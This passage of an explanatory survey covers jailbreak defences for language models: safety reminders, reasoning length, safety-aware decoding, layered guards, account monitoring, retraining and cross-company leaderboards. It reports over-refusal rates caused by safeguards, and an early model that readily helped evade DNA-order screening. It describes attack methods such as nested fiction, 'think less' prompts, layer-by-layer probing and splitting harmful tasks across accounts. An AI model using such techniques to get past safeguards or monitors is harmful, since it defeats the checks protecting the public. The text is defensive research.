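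Fang and colleagues' results for cheap defences suggest that the model matters as much as the method. The table gives attack success rates.

| Defence | Llama-3-8B: gradient-search suffix | Llama-3-8B: reworded request | Llama-3-8B: nested fiction | Qwen2.5-7B: gradient-search suffix | Qwen2.5-7B: reworded request | Qwen2.5-7B: nested fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 9% | 23.2% | 42% | 70% | 84.8% |
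| Perplexity filter | 8% | 8% | 21.9% | 33% | 70% | 82.8% |
| Examples of refusals in the prompt | 1% | 1% | 1.3% | 12% | 64% | 50.3% |
| Safety reminder | 3% | 2% | 0% | 34% | 59% | 25.8% |

A reminder nearly stopped these attacks on Llama, which already resisted most of them, but on Qwen it made a large difference only against nested fiction. Adding examples of refusals reduced Llama's accuracy at writing database queries from 97.0% to 68.5%, a loss that might not show up in a count of false refusals.

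A developer with little to spend should probably try a reminder first and measure false refusals on the actual model. A perplexity filter is worth adding mainly to catch gibberish suffixes.

### More time to think

A reasoning model can use more computation on a request by writing a longer chain of thought. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack, without training the models against the attacks.

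Much of the study used tasks with a clear right answer. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker used to try to make it answer 42. The attacker could fill the passage with examples, revise it after each failure, or optimise its embeddings directly. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the attack's success rate generally fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The same was true in most settings where the attacker planted instructions in a web page.

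For harmful requests, however, the benefit of more thinking depended on the attack. It helped against a fixed collection of known jailbreaks, but a program that could reword a request up to 25 times succeeded within a few attempts at every level of thinking. The program often removed the harmful purpose, leaving a dual-use request that the model could answer without clearly breaking OpenAI's policy. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the benchmark's judge and the policy. They may well be right, but if so, extra thinking can't resolve ambiguities in the policy.

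Human attackers found o1-preview harder to break when it did more thinking, but they still succeeded. Forty red-teamers attacked the model without knowing how much thinking it was doing. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level of thinking and 22.6 at the highest, with little difference among the three levels in between.

Attackers can also target the model's reasoning. A "think less" attack gets the model to cut its reasoning short, and worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. An operator can watch for unusually short reasoning, but unusually long reasoning isn't necessarily safe either. At every level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of cases with the most reasoning than on typical cases. Zaremba and colleagues call this "nerd sniping", because the model gets stuck in unproductive thoughts.

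In open models, longer reasoning also helped against some kinds of attack but not others. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, raised the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens. The 32-billion-parameter QwQ model ignored about 35% of planted instructions at the lowest limit and 75% at the highest, but Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests at every limit. When harmful text in the reasoning counted as a failure, which matters if users can read the reasoning, robustness to harmful requests fell by 20 to 40 percentage points as the limit rose.

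Later results vary by model. *Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) reports that attacks on GPT-5 succeeded 14% of the time with minimal reasoning, 23% with low and 0% with medium. In *Safety Paradox* (2026), high reasoning effort completely stopped a different attack on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. On Google's Gemma 4 26B, using more than 1,600 reasoning tokens only reduced that attack's success rate from 98.8% to 76.3%, and some other models did worse with more reasoning. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) offers a partial explanation. It found that extra computation helps mainly when training has already made the model somewhat robust.

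Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, doubt that thinking contributes much to the decision to refuse. In four open-weight reasoning models, a linear probe on the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would eventually refuse with up to 88% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on refusals and on compliance). The outcome rarely changed after the first fifth of the reasoning. In each model, turning thinking on reduced either attack success or false refusals, but never both. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) also found that once a model's reasoning turns harmful, its answer is seldom safe.

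Ri and colleagues then tested defences that insert safety reminders into the reasoning. One defence, which starts the reasoning with a short safety message, had these effects.

| Model | Harmful requests answered, before and after | Harmless requests refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% → 68.2% | 6.0% → 13.5% |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% → 30.7% | 21.2% → 49.1% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% → 31.9% | 38.5% → 71.9% |
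| gpt-oss-20b | 26.5% → 22.5% | 44.9% → 48.8% |

On Phi-4, the message mainly added false refusals, about two points for every point of protection. The test prompts were deliberately hard and the models had at most about 20 billion parameters, so the rates don't apply to ordinary traffic or larger models. But the rates show why a fall in attack success isn't enough to conclude that a model reasons better about safety.

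### Steering the answer as it appears

Safety-aware decoding intervenes each time the system chooses a token. SafeDecoding, from 2024, runs the original model beside an "expert" copy with extra safety training and mixes their probabilities:

$$P(x_t)=(1-\lambda)\,p_\theta(x_t)+\lambda\,p_{\theta'}(x_t).$$

Here $\theta$ is the original model, $\theta'$ is the expert and $\lambda$ sets the expert's influence. The method worked well against many prompt attacks, but when Fang and colleagues forced the first 20 tokens of Llama-3-8B's answer to be harmful, more than 80% of attacks still succeeded.

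SafeThinker varies its defence from request to request. A small classifier on the original model's final layer estimates how likely a request is to be harmful or safe. If harmful is clearly more likely, the system sends a fixed refusal. If safe is clearly more likely, the expert model writes the answer, in case the request is an attack that only looks harmless. When the two probabilities are close, the original model and the expert both help write the answer.

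For these uncertain requests, the system compares the models' probabilities at every token. Suppose the original model gives "Sure" 0.9 and "Sorry" 0.1, while the expert gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The cosine similarity is

$$\frac{0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9}{0.9^2+0.1^2}\approx0.22.$$

If agreement between the models is below a set threshold, the system chooses the expert's most likely token. If they largely agree, it mixes their probabilities as SafeDecoding does.

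On Qwen2.5-7B, SafeThinker cut the success rate of reworded requests from 70% to 0%, compared with 14% under SafeDecoding. Encoded and otherwise disguised requests still succeeded 9.4% of the time, down from 43.2%. On Llama, attacks that fixed the opening of the model's answer succeeded 3.3% to 5.5% of the time against SafeThinker. Fang and colleagues trained the system's expert with Qi and colleagues' recovery recipe. Used alone, the expert stopped more of these attacks than the full system did, but it stopped fewer that used nested fiction, all of which the full system stopped.

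Fang and colleagues measured almost no added delay on maths and database tasks, though the expert requires extra memory. Llama's conversation score fell slightly, from 6.56 to 6.39 out of 10. These tests don't include harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they provide little evidence about false refusals. Fang and colleagues tested existing attacks, and they acknowledge that an attack could avoid the token-by-token comparison if the classifier confidently mistakes it for a harmless request.

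Activation steering changes the model's internal state instead of its token probabilities. The simplest version adds a fixed refusal direction $r$ to the activations $h$ at some layer:

$$h' = h + a\,r.$$

The addition takes almost no computation, but Arditi and colleagues found that a large enough $a$ makes a model refuse harmless requests too. Newer methods therefore try to vary the intervention. *TERM* (2026) uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to guide its changes. In its developers' tests on three models, it had the highest average defence success and the lowest false refusal rate of eight inference-time defences.

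### Agents that collect attacks

*GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that judges the conversation from outside the model, using one agent for prompts and another for answers. The first agent compares each prompt with a library of known jailbreaks, then with summaries of attack strategies from research papers. If the prompt passes, the second agent compares the model's answer with examples of harmful answers. When only the second agent catches an attack, the system adds the prompt to the first agent's library.

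With an empty library and no outside material, this feedback raised the first agent's detection rate from 3.3% to 80% after about 90 attack prompts. It worked best on attacks that reuse a template and worst on those a language model keeps rewriting. The complete system detected 93.9% of attacks on the small open model ChatGLM3-6B, compared with 72.0% for Llama Guard 4, but it also flagged more harmless prompts (1.6%, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4).

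Many of the detected prompts might have failed anyway. The system caught 88.5% of the prompts that drew unsafe answers from ChatGLM3-6B, and the second agent caught only 15.9% of those the first had missed. Chang and colleagues chose three old, weakly defended models to isolate the guardrail's effect.

A harmless query has to pass both agents, which adds about 10 seconds and costs about $0.009. A million queries a day would cost $9,000, so an operator would probably reserve the system for suspicious or high-risk traffic. Chang and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks on the first agent. Planted instructions didn't reliably mislead it, and swapping in synonyms got more prompts past the library but made them easier to catch by their strategy. They didn't search in either test for prompts that would get past both agents and still produce a useful answer.

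## Combining layers and watching accounts over time

Companies usually combine several defences. A request to a commercial chatbot may have to pass a guard classifier, then the model's safety training, then another classifier that checks the answer. Engineers call this defence in depth, which *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) defines as multiple protections, so that a system can stay safe even if some of them fail. Extra layers can make an attack much harder or barely harder, depending on whether they miss the same attempts and on what an attacker learns from each blocked attempt.

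### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose layer $i$ misses an attack with probability $m_i$. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, if the $n$ layers fail independently, the attack gets past all of them with probability

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} m_i.$$

Three layers that each let through one attempt in ten would together let through one in a thousand. An attacker who has to pass all three at once, and can't tell which one blocked a failed attempt, needs about 1,000 tries on average.

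An attacker who can solve three layers separately needs about 30 tries on average, ten for each layer, because they can keep whatever worked on the previous ones. A bicycle lock with three dials has the same weakness if each dial clicks at the right digit. Adding a fourth layer of the same quality raises the average from 1,000 tries to 10,000 if the attacker must pass every layer at once, but only from 30 to 40 if they can solve each layer separately.

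The difference also determines how much a rate limit slows an attacker. At ten tries a day, 1,000 tries take over three months, while 30 take three days.

### What a block reveals

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) attacked a layered pipeline one component at a time and succeeded on 71% of clearly harmful requests, compared with 0% for an earlier attack. The test favoured the defender, because they had set the pipeline's thresholds strictly enough to refuse 15% of harmless prompts, which few companies would accept.

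Their main advice is to hide which layer blocked a request. Refusals should look the same whether they come from a classifier or from the model, for example by having the model write both. The system should also run all the remaining stages after an early one flags a request, because a fast refusal would suggest that the first layer blocked it. When McKenzie and colleagues tested the attack, Claude Opus 4's interface disclosed which component had blocked a query, and an attacker could infer this for GPT-5.

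Even when a system hides the source of a block, an attacker can practise on another system. McKenzie and colleagues developed a version of their attack on a substitute pipeline, and it succeeded on 33% of requests to the real one. They therefore recommend that companies tightly control access to their safeguard models and avoid exposing closely related models through open-weight releases or public moderation services. Training the safeguards on private data, or building them from an unpublished model, should also make practice elsewhere less useful.

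A drawback of this advice is that legitimate users who get the same vague refusal from every layer can't tell whether to reword the question or report an error.

### Layers that fail together

Real layers often miss the same attempts. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of attempts that two layers let through, and $\rho$ the correlation between their failures on the same inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the share that passes both as

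$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If each layer lets through 10% of attacks and $\rho=0$, the pair lets through 1%. With $\rho=0.5$ it lets through 5.5%, so the second layer only about halves the attacker's chances. With $\rho=1$ the second layer adds nothing.

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) cites Knight and Leveson, who measured failures in separately built versions of the same software and found that they were not independent.

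Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model from 2023, and ran an adaptive attack against each safeguard on 100 harmful requests. Without safeguards, the attack succeeded 74% of the time. An eight-billion-parameter guard classifier cut this to 3%, and a vote over altered copies of the prompt, as in SmoothLLM, cut it to 65%. The other five safeguards made no clear difference, so nearly all the protection against this attack came from the classifier.

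One of the weak safeguards, a linear probe on the model's middle layer, blocked 89% of the harmful requests when they were plainly worded, but none after the attack had adapted to it. Even the guard classifier's strength depended on the attack. A different attack, in which a language model rewrote its own prompts, succeeded against it 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget.

Shared failures between layers are easier to detect than to explain, because some requests are easier to get answered than others, and that alone makes any two layers seem to share weaknesses. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack repeatedly on the unprotected model and found a correlation of 0.62 between runs, which no pair of safeguards clearly exceeded. Request difficulty accounted for 71% of the average correlation among pairs that didn't include the guard classifier. The experiment therefore couldn't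 trace the layers' common failures to the safeguards themselves, but it didn't establish that the layers are independent.

False refusals accumulate too, because any one layer can block a request. If three layers each wrongly block 1% of legitimate requests independently, together they block $1-0.99^3$, or about 3%. Alotaibi and Ahmed's full stack refused 83% of harmless test prompts, more than the 60% predicted from measurements of the separate layers. The test prompts resembled harmful ones, so the rate on ordinary traffic should be lower, but a company that tests only the individual layers could badly underestimate the full stack's false refusal rate.

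### Which layer produced the refusal

A model might refuse a harmful request even without the safeguard its developer has just added, but the new safeguard usually gets the credit. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) counts a guard classifier's blocks separately from the model's own refusals. When the classifier blocks a request, it returns a fixed message and never passes the request to the model, so an evaluator can count those messages and then count the model's refusals among the remaining requests.

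In one experiment, researchers placed WildGuard, a guard that reads only text, in front of two open-weight models that also accept images, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. They sent 100 harmful prompts in each condition.

| What the guard read | Blocked by the guard | Refused by the model | Guard's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request inside an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
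| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

No deployed guard could work under the conditions in the last row, because an attacker doesn't supply a plain copy of a disguised request. Zhang and colleagues found that evaluation software may store both versions and pass the plain one to the guard by accident. The guard appeared to lower attack success by 38 to 59 percentage points when given the plain copy, but lowered it by 9 to 20 points when it read only what the attacker had sent.

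The top row matters more for a running system. In one comparison on InternVL3-8B, with the requests inside images, a system with an image-reading guard refused all 100 requests and a system with a text-only guard refused 91. The image-reading guard produced 99 of its system's refusals, while the text-only guard produced none, leaving the model to make all 91. A company using the text-only guard would have believed it had two layers when it had one. That mistake would have been serious on Pixtral, which often answered such requests. Attack success on Pixtral was 60% without a guard, 59% and 61% with two text-only guards, and 2% with the image-reading guard.

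These shares show which layer issued the refusals, not how much harm each layer prevented. If a guard acts first, its share includes requests that the model would have refused anyway. To measure what the guard adds, a developer has to run the same attacks with and without it.

### Bans, rate limits and the history of an account

The layers described so far judge one exchange at a time, so an attacker can fail repeatedly and keep trying. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated attack had beaten Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5 on a range of unseen harmful questions. The attack took about 660,000 and 800,000 queries respectively and was flagged repeatedly, which would probably have got the Institute's test accounts banned if they hadn't been exempt.

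Such an attack is much harder to run if the operator acts on the flags. If half of 660,000 queries were flagged and it banned each account after ten flags, the attacker would use up 33,000 accounts. The Institute recommends batch-level monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions.

An account's history can also expose a harmful goal that someone has split into harmless-looking parts. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites the case of the man who set off a bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He reportedly asked ChatGPT about the speed of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, not how to build a bomb.

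They used 50 multiple-choice biology questions to measure how much splitting helps an attacker. Leading models usually refused these questions, and weaker models usually got them wrong. A small open-weight model broke each question into parts, sent them to a stronger model and combined the replies. GPT-5 answered only 1.3% of the questions correctly when asked directly, mostly because it refused. The best ordinary jailbreak raised this to 18.7%, and splitting raised it to 50.6%. On models that refused less, splitting had little or no advantage over jailbreaks.

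Split requests are also harder to detect. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues scored detectors by how often they ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the parts of split requests.

An account's history helps identify attackers because weak evidence adds up. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and attackers are twice as likely as other users to send a certain kind of prompt. If the prompts are independent, ten of them multiply the odds by $2^{10}=1{,}024$, which raises the probability that the user is an attacker from 0.01% to about 9%. That is still too low to justify a ban, but twenty such prompts raise it to 99%, at which point a ban would nearly always be right.

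An attacker can easily defeat a monitor that reads only a user's latest prompts by asking enough harmless questions to push the suspicious ones out of view. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues instead stored up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and had a language model judge them together. This raised the detection score from 0.71 to 0.86 for Llama-3-70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for a fine-tuned Llama Guard. Attackers could still increase the number of innocent users flagged by mixing in many harmless questions.

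### Harmful work spread across accounts

Tracking one account's history helps little if the attacker opens several accounts. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against thirty targets, splitting the operation into small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic identified the misuse by connecting evidence from separate sessions.

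*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of this kind, built to test a defence. A weaker model solved none of a set of hard hacking exercises alone, but it solved 37% to 40% of them by giving disguised subtasks to helpers running GPT-5.2. A standard monitor that read one conversation at a time caught this attack about a fifth as often as it caught earlier agent attacks.

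Their defence first gives each request a suspicion score, then groups the request with similar ones from other users. If the request itself looks suspicious enough, or if the scores in its group total more than a threshold, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether to refuse. Most requests never reach this last step, so the defence adds almost no delay for about 99% of traffic.

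With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of attacks while wrongly refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. The best standard monitor caught 55% at the same false refusal rate. The improvement is useful but modest, and a 1.47% false refusal rate is high for a large service. Real services have far more than 100 harmless conversations for every attack, and the monitor's advantage narrowed as the share of harmless traffic grew.

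Six red-teamers attacked the monitor for two months. It had the unplanned benefit of catching ordinary jailbreaks too, because people reused variants of the same jailbreak after switching accounts. The red-teamers also found that using different vocabulary for related tasks could scatter an attack across groups and delay its detection. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues changed the grouping in response, but they say a determined attacker can still hide evidence and complete part of a task.

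*Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) proposes a similar defence, which retrieves related queries from a larger collection before classifying a new one.

### When nobody can link the accounts

In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked what an ideal monitor could do if the attacker's accounts had no detectable connection. In their model, legitimate users also request each piece of a harmful task. The monitor can determine exactly what each request provides, but not who will combine the answers.

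To stop a task, the monitor has to block one of its pieces, and it does least damage by choosing the piece that the fewest legitimate users want. Let $D$ be the number of legitimate requests for those least-wanted pieces, added up over all tasks. If the attacker tries each piece once, and the monitor blocks $B$ legitimate requests on average, the lowest possible attack success rate is

$$\max\left\{0,\;1-\frac{B}{D}\right\}.$$

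Suppose an attacker requests one harmful task in pieces, and 20 legitimate users want the least popular piece. To stop the attacker half the time, the monitor must turn away ten of those users on average. In Sun and colleagues' set of 91 artificial hacking tasks, stopping every attack required blocking 17.5% of legitimate requests for the same pieces.

Monitoring works better if legitimate users return under accounts that the service recognises and the attacker always uses one it doesn't. An ideal monitor could then stop every one-attempt attack while blocking only about 0.8% of those users' requests. Retries undo this advantage. With false refusals capped at 1%, an attacker succeeds 37% of the time with two attempts at each piece and 92% with sixteen. The attacker learns from each block what to change, but the operator never learns whether it stopped an attacker or a customer.

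Practical monitors did worse. Sun and colleagues compared ten policies, allowing each to block at most 1% of legitimate requests for the same pieces and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every policy either exceeded a limit or failed to stop the attacks. One of them, *TwinGate* (2026), blocked nothing at the settings that met both limits. Sun had co-developed it earlier for traffic that can't be traced to individual users.

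These results describe a near-worst case for a defender. Sun and colleagues assume that the pieces of an attack look exactly like legitimate requests and that new accounts are always available. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues' monitor worked because pieces of the same attack resembled each other and looked somewhat suspicious. Real attacks probably fall between these two cases, but no public data show how often people combine answers from separate accounts.

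Sun and colleagues suggest remedies including linking accounts reliably, charging for new ones, limiting requests and restricting what a model's tools can do. They acknowledge that these measures reduce users' access, and that stronger identification also reduces their privacy. Some credentials could let a service limit each person's accounts without learning who the person is.

Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. To judge a pattern, a company must keep conversations that users may have thought were finished, including ones about their health or legal troubles, and compare them with other people's. A mistake also does more harm than a single false refusal, since the user can lose their account. None of these studies measured either harm.

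### Repairing the system after an attack

A company can also limit how long a successful jailbreak remains useful. Sharma and colleagues expected people to keep finding weaknesses in Anthropic's classifiers, and recommended complementing the classifiers with monitoring for new jailbreaks and rapid repair.

Sangfor's guard, which the company can retrain within a day, shows how this works in a commercial product. Staff who did the same work by hand needed 40 to 90 hours. Ming and colleagues describe two ways in which the process begins. Sangfor's security team collects new jailbreak techniques from customers, its own red teaming and published research. For new kinds of harm, software also looks for conversations unlike anything in the guard's training data. It represents each conversation $x$ as a list of numbers $\phi(x)$ and computes

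$$s(x)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{x'\in N(x)}\big(1-\cos(\phi(x),\phi(x'))\big),$$

where $N(x)$ contains the ten most similar training examples. A conversation that closely matches them scores near 0. When at least 30 high-scoring conversations form a group, a person decides whether they represent a real threat, a harmless change in what customers ask, or noise.

Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless examples of the new threat. The system keeps every example that the current guard gets wrong or is unsure about, but only some of the easy ones. This selection matters because a guard tends to make mostly one kind of error on unfamiliar material. Before retraining, Sangfor's guard missed 57% of harmful requests about gambling and wrongly flagged 67% of harmless requests that used role-play.

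Each new version trains from the original base model on all the data collected so far, so that a repair doesn't undo earlier ones. Sangfor deploys it automatically only if its $F_1$ score on the new threat reaches 95 and its score on each earlier threat falls by no more than five points.

The reported retraining time doesn't include the time before an attack is noticed. Sangfor could shorten the process by removing the human confirmation at the start, but it keeps that step to make it harder for attackers to feed the system misleading examples. Retraining may also help less against an automated search like the UK AI Security Institute's, which could look for another jailbreak after each repair. Sangfor's process handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it can't yet use attacks spread over a longer conversation for retraining.

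## How well deployed systems hold

Companies usually test their own safeguards and compare each new model with its predecessor. As the safety research group FAR.AI points out in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), this comparison can show that a model has improved, but not how it compares with a competitor's. In the summer of 2026, FAR.AI therefore ran the same attacks on four commercial systems: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5.

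### The same attacks on four systems

Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI began with 67 known jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three can be used alone to make a harmful request, for instance by setting it in a story. The other 44 strengthen an attack by adding, for example, a persona, an encoding or a follow-up message. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. A program picked 1,000 of these combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose another 500.

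The attacks had 360 harmful goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. A jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, helped write the goals. Half are requests for technical details that have little legitimate use, with no stated purpose, and the other half include an openly stated harmful purpose.

Trying every combination on every goal and system would have taken more than two million conversations, so Timm and colleagues screened the combinations first. They tried each one on eight goals per domain, kept those that succeeded on at least four, and retested them on 24 new goals. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it then succeeded on at least 75% of a domain's 72 goals. The first screen discards few universal jailbreaks, since a combination that succeeds on 75% of goals has about a 97% chance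 of passing it.

| System | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over about $14,200, if one exists |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over about $14,200, if one exists |

On Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. The expert did better mostly by leaving out techniques that rarely help. Random and expert attacks succeeded in much the same domains, so the expert seems to have exploited known weak spots more efficiently rather than finding new ones.

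Neither Grok nor Gemini had a universal jailbreak in biology, although FAR.AI's launch post says a $58 attack on Grok worked in every domain. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, gives some reasons for the biology result in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He says developers started with biology, and safeguards take about a year to refine. The line between harmless and dangerous requests is also clearer in biology than in chemistry, where manufacturing knowledge has many legitimate uses.

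The biology result is less certain than the others because the automatic judge may account for part of it. Timm and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with human labels on 600 answers and found that it wrongly flagged 2.3% of unsuccessful attacks but missed 23.6% of successful ones, and 33% of those in biology. At that rate, even a technique that always worked would score 67% on average, below the 75% threshold. However, the judge can't have missed successes at the same rate for every technique, because it had found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3, the previous version.

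The judge checked for specific harmful content, so it did not count safe completions as successful attacks. The systems nearly always refused the same requests when Timm and colleagues made them without a jailbreak. According to Gleave, stating a harmful purpose made hardly any difference once a jailbreak was used. Refusing people who announce bad intentions therefore adds little protection against someone with a working jailbreak.

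### What the price includes

The prices in the table for Grok and Gemini are simple averages: the money spent on a system divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. An attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated what someone would spend before finding the first. Their imagined attacker tries each combination on eight goals, drops it if fewer than half succeed, and tests the rest on 103 goals to be confident that they work reliably. The expected cost is

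$$\bar c\,\big[8+\bar s\,(103-8)\big]\cdot\frac{|V|}{\sum_{v\in V} w_v}\cdot r.$$

Here $\bar c$ is the average price of an attempt and $\bar s$ is the share of combinations that pass the screen. $V$ is the set of combinations, and $w_v$ is the estimated probability that combination $v$ passes both tests. The factor $r \ge 1$ raises the cost when the successes are near-copies of one another, because the attacker then has fewer distinct weaknesses to find.

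Suppose an attempt costs two cents and one combination in ten passes the screen. Each combination then takes an average of 17.5 attempts and costs 35 cents. If one combination in 40 passes both tests, the search costs an average of $14, and a factor of $r=2$ raises that to $28.

This method puts the cost for Grok at $102 to $206, depending on the domain, and for Gemini at $307 to $581, leaving out biology. The two calculations can differ widely: FAR.AI's launch post advertises a cost of $24 for jailbreaking Grok for cyberattacks, while the estimate for a first jailbreak is $206. The higher figure seems closer to what an attacker would pay, since it includes the cost of making sure the jailbreak is reliable. Grok is cheaper to break than Gemini by either method.

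Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so they could estimate only a minimum cost. If a share $q$ of all combinations were universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random picks would miss them all with probability $(1-q)^{1000}$. This is 5% when $q$ is 0.3%, so the true share is probably below 0.3%. They convert this limit into a minimum cost of about $14,200 and use the same figure wherever they found nothing, including for Grok and Gemini in biology. We therefore can't use it to judge which of the two stronger systems, Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, is harder to break.

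If 0.3% of the 100 million possible combinations were universal jailbreaks, there would be about 300,000 of them. The expert's 500 failures make that many unlikely, because on Grok and Gemini the expert's combinations were at least twelve times as likely as random ones to be universal jailbreaks.

The prices cover only the fees for using each model, for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. They don't include an expert's time or the cost of replacing banned accounts. Gleave thinks bans add little to the cost for now, because people can buy access from resellers, and he suggests requiring a minimum deposit to make new accounts more expensive.

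A more important omission is the adaptive attack, in which the attacker revises the attack after seeing the system's reply. Some of the tested attacks continued over several turns, but their follow-up messages were fixed. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because repeating a search for every combination would have cost too much.

Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 models with single-message attacks and with attacks that developed over a conversation. The attack success rate rose from 2.2% with single messages to 11.2% with conversations on Claude Opus 4.5, and from 2.7% to 24.7% on GPT-5.4. It rose by more than 54 percentage points on Gemini 3 Pro but fell on three Amazon models. A ranking of models based on fixed attacks may therefore change when attackers can respond.

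Timm and colleagues treat resistance to their attacks as a minimum requirement, which they call the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a system must prevent any known or easily found version of these attacks from reliably producing practical help in the five domains. If a system fails, outsiders can break it with methods that competitors' systems already stop. Passing is much less informative, because the standard doesn't cover adaptive attacks or other kinds of harm.

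### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the effort needed to break safeguards in expert time instead of money, and has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. In its tests of two systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, the time needed to find one for biological misuse rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours. The UK government describes this as "a roughly 40-fold improvement".

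Davies adds that the testers used a public attack they already knew on the first system, so ten minutes was the time they needed to apply an existing method, not to invent one. Part of the increase may be because the second company had blocked the known attacks. That is still useful, but it doesn't show that discovering an attack had become 40 times harder.

The time a jailbreak takes also depends on what the attacker wants. Davies's team needed about five hours to jailbreak one system for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Across companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. So a company can truthfully report strong protection against weapons-related misuse while people post other harmful answers from the same model online.

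Greater capability explains little of this variation. Davies compared models' robustness in a jailbreaking contest with their scores on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and found that GPQA scores accounted for under 10% of the variation in robustness ($R^2 = 0.097$). Davies attributes most of the progress to targeted work, such as classifiers and extra training. The correlation alone can't establish that, because something else could explain the rest of the variation. The difference between five hours and ten minutes is better evidence, since the underlying model was the same.

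The institute published these times in December 2025, and they are for older systems than those on the leaderboard. Gleave estimated more recently that a determined expert would need weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's best-defended systems, though this is one person's judgement, not a measurement.

### Newer versions and conflicting rankings

A newer version of a model isn't always harder to break. Random search found more universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5 than in Grok 4.3, even though the ten biological ones from Grok 4.3 were gone.

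The jailbreak resistance of OpenAI's systems has also both improved and regressed. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, even over longer tasks. But in its November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, the company said it had adjusted what both models refuse "after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that this adjustment only partly fixed the problem.

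Outside testers at SecureBio, a biosecurity group, found a related problem before the release. They asked the model for help evading the safety checks that companies run on DNA orders (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). With OpenAI's biology classifiers switched off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. SecureBio reported the problem on October 30 and received updated versions a week later. The new model refused every request, even without the classifiers.

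With the classifiers on, the system blocked every request throughout, so a test of the complete system would have missed the weakness. SecureBio wasn't using jailbreaks, so its figures don't measure how hard the system was to break. But anyone who got past the classifiers on the early version would have met hardly any resistance from the model.

GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all 1,500 combinations in FAR.AI's test but refused only 59% of requests in OpenAI's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests. FAR.AI attacked the product with its other safeguards in place, while OpenAI may have tested the model alone, since it reported the 59% when describing improvements to the model itself. OpenAI's tests may also contain stronger attacks.

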